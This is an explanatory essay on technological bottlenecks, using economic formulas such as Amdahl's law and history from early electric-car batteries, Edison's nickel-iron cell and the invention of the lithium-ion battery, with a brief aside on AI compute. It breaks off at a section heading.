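# How a single slow technology can hold back a field, from batteries to AI computing power

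## What a technological bottleneck is and how to calculate its effect

A technological bottleneck is a component or input whose slow improvement or short supply limits what a whole system can do. Batteries, the standard example, held back the first electric cars in the 1890s, later limited how long portable electronics could run, and still limit aircraft and robots. Forecasters now ask whether chips, memory or electricity could slow artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. Answering that question takes a few definitions, some arithmetic, and an account of how people respond once they notice a bottleneck.

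In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) gave the example of a hi-fi set in which a poor loudspeaker cancels the benefit of a good amplifier. An even better amplifier would make no audible difference, while a better loudspeaker would improve the sound immediately. The loudspeaker is the binding constraint, the one limit that, if relaxed, would let output rise now. The amplifier has slack, meaning capacity that nobody can use yet. Once the owner buys good loudspeakers, the binding constraint may become the amplifier, the recording, or the room.

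A component can also improve slowly without holding back the system. The power cord of a hi-fi set has hardly changed in decades, and listeners are no worse off. Much imprecise discussion of bottlenecks comes from confusing how fast a component improves with whether it limits the system.

### Watts, watt-hours and energy density

Several of the cases concern energy and use watts and watt-hours. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses or delivers energy. A watt-hour is a unit of energy, equal to one watt of power for one hour. A portable loudspeaker that draws 10 watts plays for five hours on a 50 watt-hour battery. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (100 million watts) around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day.

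Energy density is the energy stored per unit of mass or volume, and the same battery can have quite different values for the two. The loudspeaker's battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) and 500 watt-hours per litre (Wh/L), so it weighs 250 grams and fills a tenth of a litre. An owner who wants ten hours of music can carry twice as much battery, find a loudspeaker that draws half the power, or wait for a battery with twice the energy density. The extra 250 grams hardly matter on a shelf, but they do in an aircraft, because lifting a heavier battery takes more power, which drains the battery faster.

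Batteries also have a limit on power. A battery that stores plenty of energy may still release it too slowly for a take-off or hard acceleration, so increasing the energy it stores does not necessarily solve this problem.

### How unequal improvement rates compound

Small differences in yearly improvement grow very large over a couple of decades. A component that improves by a fraction *r* each year is better by a factor of (1 + *r*)ⁿ after *n* years. Doubling every two years, which is about 41% a year, gives a factor of 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, after 20 years. Improving by 6% a year gives 1.06²⁰, or about 3.2. If two components start out equal and improve at these rates, one ends up more than 300 times better than the other. This is roughly how chips in phones and laptops came to improve so much more than their batteries.

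The slower part may not limit the system at first. Suppose it starts with ten times the capacity the system needs, and this need grows at the same rate as the faster part. The faster part gains about 33% a year on the slower one, so the tenfold reserve lasts about eight years, and the slower part looks harmless until then. A hundredfold reserve would last about sixteen years.

A 300-fold gap would mean a 300-fold loss only if each unit of the fast component always needed the same amount of the slow one, and designers spend much of their time reducing that amount.

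### Three ways to calculate the effect

How much a slow part costs the system depends on how far the other parts can make up for it. On the strictest assumption they cannot do so at all. A bicycle takes one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with 100 frames and 120 wheels can make

bicycles = min(frames, wheels ÷ 2) = min(100, 60) = 60.

A thousand more frames would leave the answer at 60. Economists call this a Leontief function. Similarly, when all the machines on a production line run at once, the slowest one sets the line's output. If three machines in a row can process 100, 40 and 70 parts an hour, the line produces 40. Raising the second machine's rate to 60 increases output by half. Raising it to 200 increases output only to 70, because the third machine is then the slowest.

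Real production does not always follow the minimum rule. Mustafin (2017), in *A Bottleneck Principle for Techno-Metabolic Chains*, worked out conditions under which it holds. He modelled a chain of links, each with a fixed number of processing units that are either idle or busy. As more material arrives at a link, the link's output rises and then levels off, because each unit can do only one job at a time. Half-finished goods pile up in front of the slowest link, and this stock shields it from changes earlier in the chain. Total output then depends only on the slowest link, provided that every link's output levels off in this way and little material is lost between links. If a lot of material spoils on the way, speeding up an earlier link also raises total output, because more material survives to reach the slowest one.

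Other processes take their steps in turn. For these the right formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a task runs *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and 90 of them can be sped up. Making that part ten times faster leaves 9 + 10 = 19 hours, so the whole job is 5.3 times faster. Making it a hundred times faster leaves 10.9 hours, an overall gain of 9.2 times. However fast that part becomes, the other 10 hours remain, which limits the overall gain to 10 times. The first tenfold speed-up therefore saves 81 hours, while all further speed-ups can save at most 9 more. This limit assumes that the job stays the same. People with faster tools often take on larger jobs in which the fast part has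 a bigger share, and this raises the limit.

The third formula covers everything from strict proportions to easy replacement. Economists write output *Y* from two inputs *A* and *B*, with equal weights, as

*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which cost-conscious producers change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. This function is called the constant-elasticity function because it keeps σ constant. Suppose both inputs start at 1, and *A* rises to 100 while *B* stays at 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), about 2 times its starting level. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output rises to (5 + 0.5)², about 30 times its starting level.

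| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input rises 100-fold | Ceiling if that input rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the minimum function) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, the scarce input always caps output eventually, but the cap can be far away. With equal weights, the cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output, which is 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 512 times at 0.9. A forecaster who knows only that the elasticity is below 1 therefore knows little about how much the next hundredfold increase in the other input will raise output. The elasticity is also hard to estimate, because one input has seldom grown 100-fold while the other stayed fixed. Disagreements about whether compute can replace labour in AI research are largely disagreements about the value of this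 elasticity.

### How imbalances direct inventors

All three formulas treat the slow part as fixed, but in practice engineers try to improve it. Rosenberg asked how they choose what to improve. The economist John Hicks had argued in 1932 that more expensive labour leads firms to invent labour-saving machines. Later economists objected that a firm gains from cutting any cost. If so, profit explains why firms look for improvements but not where they look. Rosenberg found part of the answer in the technology itself. When one part of a process improves more than the others, the people running the process can see what prevents them from using the gain, and they work on what he called "the most restrictive constraint".

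The English cotton industry of the eighteenth century is a textbook case of a technological bottleneck. John Kay's flying shuttle made weaving faster, so weavers ran short of yarn. Inventors then mechanised spinning, which produced more yarn than the weavers could use. The shortage of weavers eventually led to Edmund Cartwright's power loom.

A better-documented sequence began at the Paris Exposition of 1900, where Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel. In heavy cuts through hard metal, the tools ran at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain or drive the work fast enough. Within about a decade, manufacturers had redesigned the frame, the drive and the controls. They went further than the new steel required, replacing stepped pulleys with gearboxes that an operator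 could shift with a lever. Milling machines had the opposite problem, because their cutters failed before the machine reached full power. A redesigned cutter removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

Sudden shortages had a similar effect. In the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and German chemists perfected a way to fix nitrogen from the air. In the Second World War, the Japanese occupation of south-east Asia cut the United States off from natural rubber, and American chemists perfected a synthetic version. In both cases, people working on a substitute knew that buyers already existed, which removed one of the usual risks of invention.

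Rosenberg cautioned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they are able to solve. Most of his examples also end in a solution. Problems that people worked on and then abandoned leave fewer machines for historians to study.

### Hughes and the reverse salient

In *Networks of Power* (1983), Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called the lagging part of a system a "reverse salient". In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the term to a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where a German advance had pushed a dent into the French line and the French had to concentrate their forces there. Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck", which he found "too rigid, too simple". A front moves unevenly, and a section can be seen to lag only by comparison with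 the rest. His example was the filament in Thomas Edison's electric lamp. As long as filaments burned out quickly, no other improvement could make electric lighting a business.

Direct-current transmission is the best-known case from his book. Edison's first power stations, in the 1880s, supplied current that flowed in one direction at about 110 volts. Power equals voltage times current, so 11 kilowatts at 110 volts takes 100 amperes. The wire turns part of that power into heat, and the loss grows with the square of the current. At 1,100 volts, the same 11 kilowatts takes only 10 amperes, and the same wire loses a hundredth as much. But lamps in people's homes needed a low voltage, and no cheap device could step direct current down at the customer's end. Companies could use thicker wire instead, but sending the same power twice as far with the same loss took wire of twice the length and twice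 the cross-section, which is four times the copper. According to Physics World, power stations therefore had to be within about a kilometre of their customers.

Edison extended the range with a three-wire system that saved copper, but he stayed with direct current. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, overcame this limit because a transformer can raise or lower its voltage cheaply. A transformer has two coils of wire and passes energy from one to the other through a changing magnetic field. George Westinghouse's company was selling such a system by 1886. In *The Weakest Link*, published in strategy+business, the business writer Nicholas Carr credits Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor with breaking the limit, but the transformer solved the problem of distance. The motor gave alternating current a second large use besides lighting.

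Thomas Hughes's history of electric power supports the idea that a visible obstacle attracts people to work on it. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how generators, transformers, lamps and motors each posed well-known problems, and how several inventors often solved the same one independently at about the same time. This suggests that the concentration of effort mattered more than any one inventor.

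Progress then stops at the next weakest part. Carr also pointed out on his blog, Rough Type, that an old problem can return. Engineers had long considered refrigeration solved, until the heat from computer chips made it a limit again.

### When the effort fails

On both accounts, people have a strong incentive to remove a bottleneck because so much value depends on its removal. Even so, many bottlenecks have caused long delays.

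One reason is that the people who feel the problem may be unable to solve it. Rosenberg thought this was why imbalances prompted less innovation in agriculture than in manufacturing. Machine builders had the skill to solve the technical problems they met. Farmers could see that their soil was poor, but they couldn't fix it until soil chemistry, genetics and the colleges that taught them had developed.

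Effort can also go into the wrong repair, because a good patch can remove much of the pressure to find something better. Hughes distinguished conservative inventions, which correct a weak point in an existing system, from radical ones, which begin a new system and which established companies often reject. Edison's three-wire network was conservative, and so was the metal sheath that John Northrop designed around 1930 for the fixed wheels of aircraft, whose drag was limiting their speed. In strategy+business, Carr describes how the sheath seemed to be winning out over retractable wheels until 1937, when Niels Christensen's O-ring, a small rubber seal, made them practical by stopping leaks in hydraulic systems. That account is a little too simple, since the Douglas DC-3 airliner already flew with retractable wheels in 1935.

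Even when the right people are working on the right problem, their progress depends on what is causing the delay. Four causes recur in the history of batteries, computers and electricity supply.

A physical ceiling exists where a law of nature or the properties of a material limit what a design can do. Rosenberg mentions sixteenth-century armourers, who had to make plate that stopped bullets and still let a man move. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces, and by the mid-seventeenth century foot soldiers commonly wore a leather jerkin. More skill could not have raised the ceiling for plate armour, but a design that uses a different material or principle may have a higher one.

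A bottleneck can be a missing invention, something that physics allows but nobody yet knows how to make. James Watt's steam engine needed a cylinder bored accurately enough for the piston to fit. He made his first from hammered tin and stuffed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags, and the engine became commercially viable only when John Wilkinson's boring mill could cut an accurate cylinder. Similarly, Edison lacked the converter he needed to transmit direct current over long distances. *Power Electronics in Electric Utilities* (Nozari and Patel, 1988) reviews long-distance transmission by high-voltage direct current as a growing industry, one that relies on electronic converters unknown in the 1880s. An engineer of Edison's time could easily have mistaken the lack of a converter for a physical limit, and forecasters face the same difficulty with any component that has stopped improving.

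Another kind of bottleneck is a long lead time, where the method is known and the buyers have the money, but the factory, power station or cable takes years to plan and build. Getting permission can take longer than construction. London had access to the same electrical technology as Chicago, but it ended up with many small power stations because its local governments guarded their independence. Understanding Society reports that the city's industrial development suffered as a result. Political delay fits this category imperfectly because, unlike a construction schedule, a dispute over jurisdiction may have no end date.

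The last cause is price. The product works, but it costs more than its users would gain from it. This limit can disappear without any technical progress if users become richer or find a more valuable use for the product. What looks like a price limit may also be the result of one of the other causes, and a fair way to check is to ask what ten times the money would have bought. It would have bought Edison ten times the copper, but because the copper needed grows with the square of the distance, his current would have travelled only about three times as far.

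## Early electric cars and their batteries, 1890s to 1920s

Around 1900, electric, steam and petrol cars competed for a very small American market. US factories sold 4,100 cars in 1900, according to Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*. Petrol cars made up about a fifth of the output and the rest were electric or steam, according to Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. According to Oesper Collections' *The Edison Nickel-Iron Alkaline* (2013), nine in ten motor cabs in New York were electric in 1899.

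Steam, petrol and electric cars each had a drawback. A steam car took time to raise pressure and needed fresh water every 20 miles or so. A petrol car was noisy, and the driver had to start it with a hand crank that could kick back and break an arm. An electric car started at once and had no gears to change, but a full charge took hours. Electric motors could power a fast car, and in April 1899 the Belgian driver Camille Jenatzy took one past 65 miles an hour. But ordinary electric cars usually travelled at 10 to 15 miles an hour because speed drained the battery. A small petrol car such as the Oldsmobile runabout of 1901 could reach about 20.

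Cain's figures imply an average factory price of about $1,000 for a car in 1900, roughly two years' pay for a factory worker. The Oldsmobile cost $650. Anthropocene's *Q: Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road?* (2021) reports that electric cars cost more on average, mostly because their makers aimed at wealthy buyers. It also reports that electric and petrol cars had similar ranges, which grew at similar rates until the mid-1910s. But a petrol driver could refill from a can in a few minutes.

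By 1905, electric cars had nearly lost the market to petrol cars. *Automobile Industry*, a newspaper summary of that year's census, lists 1,425 electric cars out of roughly 22,000 built, or about 6.5%. That was not far below the number of electric cars built in 1900, but petrol cars had accounted for nearly all the growth since then.

### How much energy a car could carry

The lead-acid battery, which Gaston Planté invented around 1860, has plates of lead and lead peroxide in sulphuric acid. *The New Edison Storage Battery* (Kennelly, 1901), a lecture given in May of that year, put the energy density of lead batteries of the time at 8.8 to 13.2 Wh/kg. Makers could raise it by using lighter plates, but these wore out quickly. Kennelly said weight had been the main obstacle to battery-powered vehicles for the previous twenty years.

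Petrol releases about 12,000 Wh of heat per kilogram when it burns, around 1,100 times what a lead battery stores at 11 Wh/kg, but the engine wastes most of this energy. Suppose that an early petrol car delivered a tenth of it to the wheels, and an electric car delivered three quarters of the energy in its battery. A kilogram of petrol would then have done 1,200 Wh of useful work and a kilogram of battery about 8 Wh, still a difference of about 145 times.

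A delivery van shows what this meant in practice. In 1912 Commercial Motor's *The New Edison Nickel Battery* described a Detroit van that, according to its sellers, had travelled 58.7 miles on one charge and used 189 Wh a mile. With its full load and a driver it weighed about 2,000 kg, so it used about 0.095 Wh per mile for each kilogram of total weight, assuming that it was fully loaded on that trip. If energy use rises in proportion to weight, then

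range = *f* × *d* ÷ *c*,

where *f* is the battery's share of the total weight, *d* is its energy density and *c* is the energy used per mile per kilogram. With a lead battery at 11 Wh/kg, the range is 116 miles times *f*. Even a van that consisted entirely of battery would therefore stop after 116 miles.

For a range of 60 miles, the battery would have to make up 52% of the total weight. The rest of this van, with load and driver, weighed about 1,600 kg, so the battery would weigh about 1,700 kg. A petrol engine could do the same work with about 7 kg of fuel. For 30 miles, the battery would weigh about 560 kg. Doubling the range triples the battery's weight because much of the extra battery is needed to carry the battery itself. A lead battery could therefore work tolerably well in a town vehicle but be hopeless for touring.

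### Edison's nickel-iron battery

Thomas Edison wanted a battery that was lighter than a lead battery and that careless drivers couldn't ruin. His cell had plates of iron and nickel oxide in a solution of potash. Kennelly called it an "oxygen-lift" because charging moves oxygen from the iron to the nickel, and discharging lets it return. The liquid only carries the current, so the cell needs little liquid. In a lead cell, the acid takes part in the reaction, and the liquid makes up about a quarter of the cell's weight.

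Kennelly promised that the new cell would store 30.8 Wh/kg, charge fully in as little as an hour, and cost no more per kilowatt-hour than lead cells. Hibbert soon tested it independently. His *Test Report* (1901) gives a measured capacity of 11.8 Wh per pound, or 26 Wh/kg, and says the cell could take 70 to 75% of its charge in an hour. He put its output per pound 25 to 50% above that of durable lead cells made for vehicles. Kennelly's figures had implied an advantage of two to three and a half times, so Kennelly had probably chosen a poor lead cell for comparison. Hibbert had not seen a road test, and he warned that only road use would show how long the new cell would last.

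Edison announced in 1903 that his battery was ready, but he withdrew it in 1904. Crennell and Lea explain in *Alkaline Accumulators* (1928) that the cells lost capacity because of the graphite in them. Nickel oxide conducts electricity badly, so Edison had mixed it with graphite and packed the mixture into flat steel pockets. The graphite swelled the plate and slowly oxidised, and the material lost contact with the steel.

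In September 1904, the Wall Street Journal's *Mr. Edison's Storage Battery* (1904) reported that Edison had overcome the battery's defects and would soon sell it. Fixing them took about four more years. One laboratory notebook from this period, now in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, lists experiments numbered 1 to 645. According to a passage from a biography of Edison, reposted as *The Development Of The Edison Storage Battery* (2013), some owners of the first type came back to order more and told him they were entirely satisfied.

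The version Edison launched in 1908 had flakes of pure nickel in place of graphite and perforated steel tubes in place of pockets. A machine rammed 630 alternating layers of nickel hydroxide and nickel flake into each tube. The design was durable, and Salkind notes in *Thomas Alva Edison* that it hardly changed until 1960.

The smallest Edison vehicle cell stored about 28 Wh/kg in an assembled battery, according to figures in *Thomas A. Edison's Latest Invention* (Baker, 1911). A family electric car averaged 144 miles on a charge over four trips from Manhattan. The longest trip was 172 miles at an average of 10.93 miles an hour, or almost 16 hours of driving. For a one-ton truck, Baker listed an Edison battery at 900 pounds and a lead battery of equal capacity at 1,550 pounds.

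That comparison puts lead at about 16 Wh/kg, well above Kennelly's range. The lead battery needed to drive the delivery van 60 miles would then weigh about 0.9 tonnes instead of 1.7, and the Edison battery would weigh about 0.4 tonnes. Edison's battery was clearly better, but lead was more competitive in 1911 than Kennelly's 1901 figures suggest.

The Edison battery fell far short of its promise on price. In 1919 Commercial Motor's *Batteries for electric vehicles* put its purchase price at up to two or three times that of a lead battery with the same output. Crennell and Lea add that it returned only 50 to 55% of the energy used to charge it, against 75% for lead, and that it lost capacity in the cold. The wasted electricity mattered less than the price, since they estimated that energy was only about 10% of a vehicle's running costs even with the less efficient battery. A delivery company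 could recover the higher price over a long working life, but a private buyer had less reason to pay it. According to *Edison Battery*, on the enthusiasts' site Detroit Electric, the battery was a $600 option on an electric car in 1914, when a new Ford Model T cost $619.

The delay also hurt electric cars. American car sales rose from 11,200 in 1903 to 63,500 in 1908, when both the improved battery and the Model T appeared. From 1912 Cadillac fitted an electric starter, powered by a small lead battery, which let drivers start a petrol car without a hand crank and removed one of the electric car's best selling points.

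As late as January 1914, Henry Ford told reporters that the problem was to build a light battery that would run for long distances, according to Left Field Bikes' *Thomas Edison & Henry Ford's Electric Cars*. He and Edison were planning a cheap electric car that would weigh 1,100 pounds, including a 405-pound battery. An Edison battery of that weight would have given the car a range of roughly 85 miles with two people aboard, assuming it used as much energy per kilogram as the van. Ford and Edison never put the car on sale.

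### Taxi companies and electricity grids

The historian David Kirsch rejected the battery explanation as too simple in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000). His main example is the Electric Vehicle Company, a leading maker of electric cars that concentrated on city taxis. It grew out of a cab service that the engineers Henry Morris and Pedro Salom opened in New York in March 1897, according to passages of Kirsch's book quoted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog.

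The company mounted its batteries in interchangeable racks, so depot workers could replace a flat battery with a charged one and send the cab straight back to work. Cab trips were short, and trained staff could look after the delicate lead cells. The company therefore needed spare batteries and a well-run depot more than a breakthrough in chemistry. In Kirsch's account, petrol cars began to dominate after the company collapsed. Car makers, battery makers and power companies also failed to agree on what the electric car was for, according to *Distant dream*, Down To Earth's review of his book.

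Supporters of electric cars had expected people to use electric cars in town and petrol cars for touring, but petrol drivers drove in town as well. This suggests that the battery held electric cars back, because a household with one car will often choose the car that can also make long trips, even if most of its trips are short.

In a passage quoted by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, Kirsch wrote that no electric car had been able to compete effectively since 1902, whatever its battery. Edison's relaunched battery lends this some support, because it stored about 70% more energy per kilogram than lead batteries and electric cars still kept losing ground. But it also cost far more, so the relaunch could not show how electric cars would have fared with a battery that was both light and cheap.

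Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) later blamed electricity supply in a statistical study, *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*. They used data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942. They combined each model's specifications with local information on roads, petrol supply and electricity generation, and estimated how these conditions affected a manufacturer's choice between electric and petrol cars.

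Electric cars cost about as much as petrol cars with similar performance and features. Their makers tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Good roads helped too, since heavy batteries made electric cars harder to drive on poor rural roads. Taalbi and Nielsen used the model to estimate what manufacturers would have done if the 1917 or 1922 electricity grid had existed in 1902. Electric cars would probably have become the main type, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, gives their market share as 68 to 79% if the grid had been 20 years ahead. Taalbi and Nielsen thought the most plausible outcome was a dual system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars stronger in the countryside, as Kirsch had also suggested.

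Their data cover far more than one company, and they make it hard to maintain that early electric cars were simply bad products. The simulated market shares are less reliable. Makers of electric cars may have chosen cities with good electricity supply because those cities also had rich customers, short trips and paved roads, and a statistical model can only partly separate these influences. The simulations also assume a grid 20 years ahead of its time, which is far outside the range of the data. And equal prices for equal performance did not help a buyer who wanted the cheapest car that could go anywhere.

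### How much the battery explains

A better grid and a better battery can partly replace each other. A driver who can charge at every stop needs less range and can use a lighter battery. Commercial Motor reported in 1912 that American lighting companies were already putting up charging posts in the streets so that vans could charge while they loaded. Batteries storing 11 or 16 Wh/kg could have been sufficient in a city with enough posts, but not between distant towns, because the weight calculation leaves very little room for the vehicle or its load.

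The battery was one of several reasons electric cars lost to petrol cars before 1910, and in cities it was perhaps not the main one. If the taxi business had survived, or electricity had reached more homes, many more electric cars could have been on the road with the same lead-acid batteries.

Most American households still had poor electricity supply or none in the early 1930s. Nearly all had electricity by the mid-1950s, but electric cars did not come back. Taalbi and Nielsen attribute this to lock-in, meaning that by the 1910s the industry had committed itself to petrol and had little reason to change. Factories and filling stations built around petrol must have made a return harder. But the batteries available in 1955 were also not much better than those of 1911, and electric cars returned in large numbers only with lithium-ion cells, which stored several times as much energy per kilogram.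 The battery probably explains most of the delay, but only part of why electric cars first lost to petrol.

Electric vehicles survived where short range mattered little. Nearly 9,000 battery vehicles were at work in America by 1912. The Adams Express Company had bought more than 150 with Edison batteries, according to the manufacturer's advertisement in the magazine that carried Baker's article. Delivery vans followed known routes and returned each night to a depot with a charger. British dairies used electric milk floats for much of the twentieth century. Their rounds were short, with constant stops, and a quiet motor was welcome early in the morning. In a forklift, the weight of a lead battery is useful because the truck needs a counterweight to balance its load.

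## How the lithium-ion battery was invented and why battery chemistry improves slowly, 1970s to 1990s

Most rechargeable batteries of the twentieth century used chemistry from the nineteenth. Lead-acid cells were the oldest, and the Swedish engineer Waldemar Jungner described nickel-iron and nickel-cadmium cells in 1899, shortly before Edison's version. The next chemistry, nickel-metal hydride, didn't reach a large market until 1989. *Up-to-Date Development of Lithium-Ion Batteries in Japan*, a review article, calls it surprising that nineteenth-century designs still powered the latest electronic devices. In 1991 Sony began selling a lithium-ion battery that stored about 80 Wh/kg, nearly three times as much as Edison's vehicle cells of 1911. It had taken about 20 years to develop, and almost every part differed from the original plan.

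### How a rechargeable cell works

A rechargeable cell has two electrodes, which differ in how strongly they hold electrons. An electrolyte between them, usually a liquid, lets ions (electrically charged atoms) pass but blocks electrons. A thin porous sheet called the separator keeps the electrodes from touching.

When a lithium-ion cell powers a lamp, lithium atoms in the negative electrode, or anode, split into electrons and positive ions. The electrons flow through the lamp and light it, while the ions cross the electrolyte, and both reach the positive electrode, or cathode. A charger drives them back to the anode.

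The voltage is the energy that each unit of charge delivers, and it depends on the two electrode materials. The amount of charge depends on how many ions the electrodes can hold. Engineers measure it in ampere-hours (Ah), where one ampere-hour is a current of one ampere for one hour. Then

energy (Wh) = charge (Ah) × voltage (V).

A cell that holds 2 Ah at 3.7 volts stores 7.4 Wh. The same charge would store only 4 Wh at the 2 volts of a lead cell.

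Lithium is a promising battery material because it is the lightest metal, so a kilogram contains many atoms, and because it gives up electrons readily, which allows a high voltage. But it reacts with water, so it could not be used with the water-based acids and alkalis in older batteries. In 1958 William Harris, a doctoral student, described a group of solvents called carbonates in which chemists could handle reactive metals. Lithium batteries still use them.

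### From lithium metal to carbon

In the early 1970s, chemists planned to use lithium metal as the anode but still needed a cathode. The plates of a lead-acid battery turn into a different compound at every discharge, which gradually wears them out. Chemists wanted a solid cathode that could take in and release lithium ions while keeping its structure, a process called intercalation.

Titanium disulfide can do this because it consists of flat layers with gaps between them. Stanley Whittingham, working at the oil company Exxon, proposed it as an electrode in 1973 and demonstrated a working 2.5-volt battery in 1976. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019), one version went through 1,100 light charges and discharges with no significant loss. Exxon later built cells of up to 45 Wh.

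The cathode worked, but charging made the lithium anode dangerous. As lithium returns to the metal surface, it settles unevenly. Small bumps attract more lithium than their surroundings and grow into needles called dendrites. A needle that pierces the separator short-circuits the two electrodes, which can start a fire. Exxon tried an alloy of lithium and aluminium, which reduced the danger but shortened the battery's life. It also replaced its first electrolyte salt, which was unstable, but lithium deposited less well with the new one.

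Exxon's project stopped, and other companies had no more success. Two more lithium-metal batteries reached the market, one with a molybdenum sulfide cathode and the other with a vanadium oxide cathode, but both were unsafe. Another, with a manganese dioxide cathode, wore out quickly unless it was charged over several hours, and few people bought it.

Some researchers therefore proposed giving up lithium metal and storing the ions inside a solid in both electrodes. Without metal on the anode, dendrites would be much less likely to form. But any such anode would hold less charge per gram than lithium metal and lower the cell's voltage, so the cell needed a higher-voltage cathode to compensate.

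In 1979 and 1980, John Goodenough and his colleagues at Oxford found that lithium cobalt oxide could serve as a higher-voltage cathode than titanium disulfide. Goodenough had reasoned that oxygen atoms, which are smaller than sulphur atoms and attract electrons more strongly, would produce a higher voltage in a similar layered structure. Lithium cobalt oxide reached at least 4 volts against lithium metal. It also already contains lithium when it is made, so a manufacturer can assemble the cell in its discharged state, with an empty anode, and never handle metallic lithium. Titanium disulfide conducts electricity better and can give up more of its lithium, but these advantages mattered less than the higher voltage.

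Graphite was the obvious material for the anode. Its stacked sheets of carbon can hold one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms, but in the electrolytes of the time, solvent molecules slipped between the sheets along with the ions and peeled the graphite apart.

Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, avoided this problem in 1985. He had tried a conducting plastic and then carbon fibres before settling on petroleum coke, a refinery product. Coke has small graphite-like regions surrounded by disordered carbon. His group believed the disordered carbon protected these regions from peeling. To test the cell's safety, Yoshino built a remote-controlled device that dropped a weight on it. The lithium-ion cells did not burn or explode, while cells with lithium-metal anodes reacted more violently.

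Sony's battery combined a coke anode with a cobalt oxide cathode. It stored 80 Wh/kg and about 200 Wh/L, and it charged to as much as 4.1 volts.

Graphite became usable at about the same time, when researchers tried ethylene carbonate as a solvent. They had generally ignored it because it is solid at room temperature, but other solvents can thin it. On the first charge, ethylene carbonate reacts with the graphite to form a film that lets lithium ions through and keeps solvent molecules out. Nobody had planned this reaction, and reactions of this kind usually ruin a battery. Sony moved from coke to a harder carbon and then to graphite, raising the energy density to about 120 Wh/kg and then about 155. The Academy puts the first graphite cells at about 400 Wh/L, twice the 1991 figure.

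### The energy ceiling of graphite and cobalt oxide

Atomic weights set an upper limit on how much charge this pair of materials can store. About 7 grams of lithium deliver 26.8 ampere-hours (Ah) when each atom gives up one electron. The graphite that holds this lithium weighs 72 grams, so its capacity is 26.8 ÷ 72 = 0.372 Ah per gram, or 372 milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g).

Lithium cobalt oxide containing the same amount of lithium weighs 98 grams, so it would store 274 mAh/g if all the lithium could leave. According to *electrode materials for lithium ion batteries*, a technical article from the chemical supplier Sigma-Aldrich, only about half can come out below 4.2 volts, which limits the capacity to about 140 mAh/g. Charging to a higher voltage releases more lithium, but the crystal becomes unstable and the electrolyte starts to break down, so the cell wears out sooner.

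Both electrodes have to hold the same charge. To deliver 1 Ah, a cell needs 1,000 ÷ 140 = 7.1 grams of cobalt oxide and 1,000 ÷ 372 = 2.7 grams of graphite, or 9.8 grams together. The capacity of the pair is therefore

1 ÷ (1/140 + 1/372) ≈ 102 mAh/g.

At an average of 3.7 volts, this comes to about 376 Wh per kilogram of active material, the part of the cell that stores energy.

The same formula shows that inventors gave up far less energy by abandoning lithium metal than its capacity suggests, and they gained a battery that people could safely carry. Lithium metal holds about 3,860 mAh/g, ten times as much as graphite. With the same cathode and voltage, however, it would raise the total only from 376 to about 500 Wh/kg, because the cobalt oxide already makes up nearly three quarters of the active weight. Even an anode that weighed nothing would give no more than 518. Doubling the cathode's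 capacity with graphite would bring the total to about 590, so a twofold improvement in the heavier electrode helps more than a tenfold improvement in the lighter one. As with Amdahl's law, the part that stays the same limits the gain.

Sony's first commercial battery stored about a fifth of the 376 Wh/kg ceiling, although the comparison is slightly unfair because coke holds less lithium than graphite and gives a lower average voltage. The graphite version reached about 41% of that ceiling.

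The rest of the weight goes into parts that store no energy. Each electrode is a coating on a metal foil that carries the current, copper for the anode and aluminium for the cathode. The coating includes glue and often carbon powder to help it conduct. The cell also needs a separator, electrolyte and a strong can. Some lithium stays trapped in the film on the graphite after the first charge. Makers also add spare graphite so that lithium does not build up as metal.

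Estimates of this extra weight vary widely. DoITPoMS's *Lithium cell capacity and specific energy density*, a university teaching page, puts it at typically 20% of the active weight, which would leave 313 Wh/kg. For extra weight alone to explain Sony's 155 Wh/kg, it would have to be about 140% of the active weight. *Battery metrics* (2023) argues against another shortcut, dividing the theoretical figure by four, by comparing two quite different types of modern battery. The rule also fails for Sony's cells, where the ratio of theoretical to actual energy density was 4.7 in 1991 and 2.4 for the graphite version.

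Engineers can raise a cell's energy density by using thinner foil, a lighter can and thicker coatings, which need less foil for the same amount of active material. But ions take longer to cross a thick coating, so the cell delivers less power. The possible gain is also limited. If Sony's engineers could have removed every gram of inactive material from the graphite cell, its energy density would have risen to 2.4 times its original value. At 5% a year, the cell would have reached that limit in 18 years.

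### Why batteries cannot shrink like transistors

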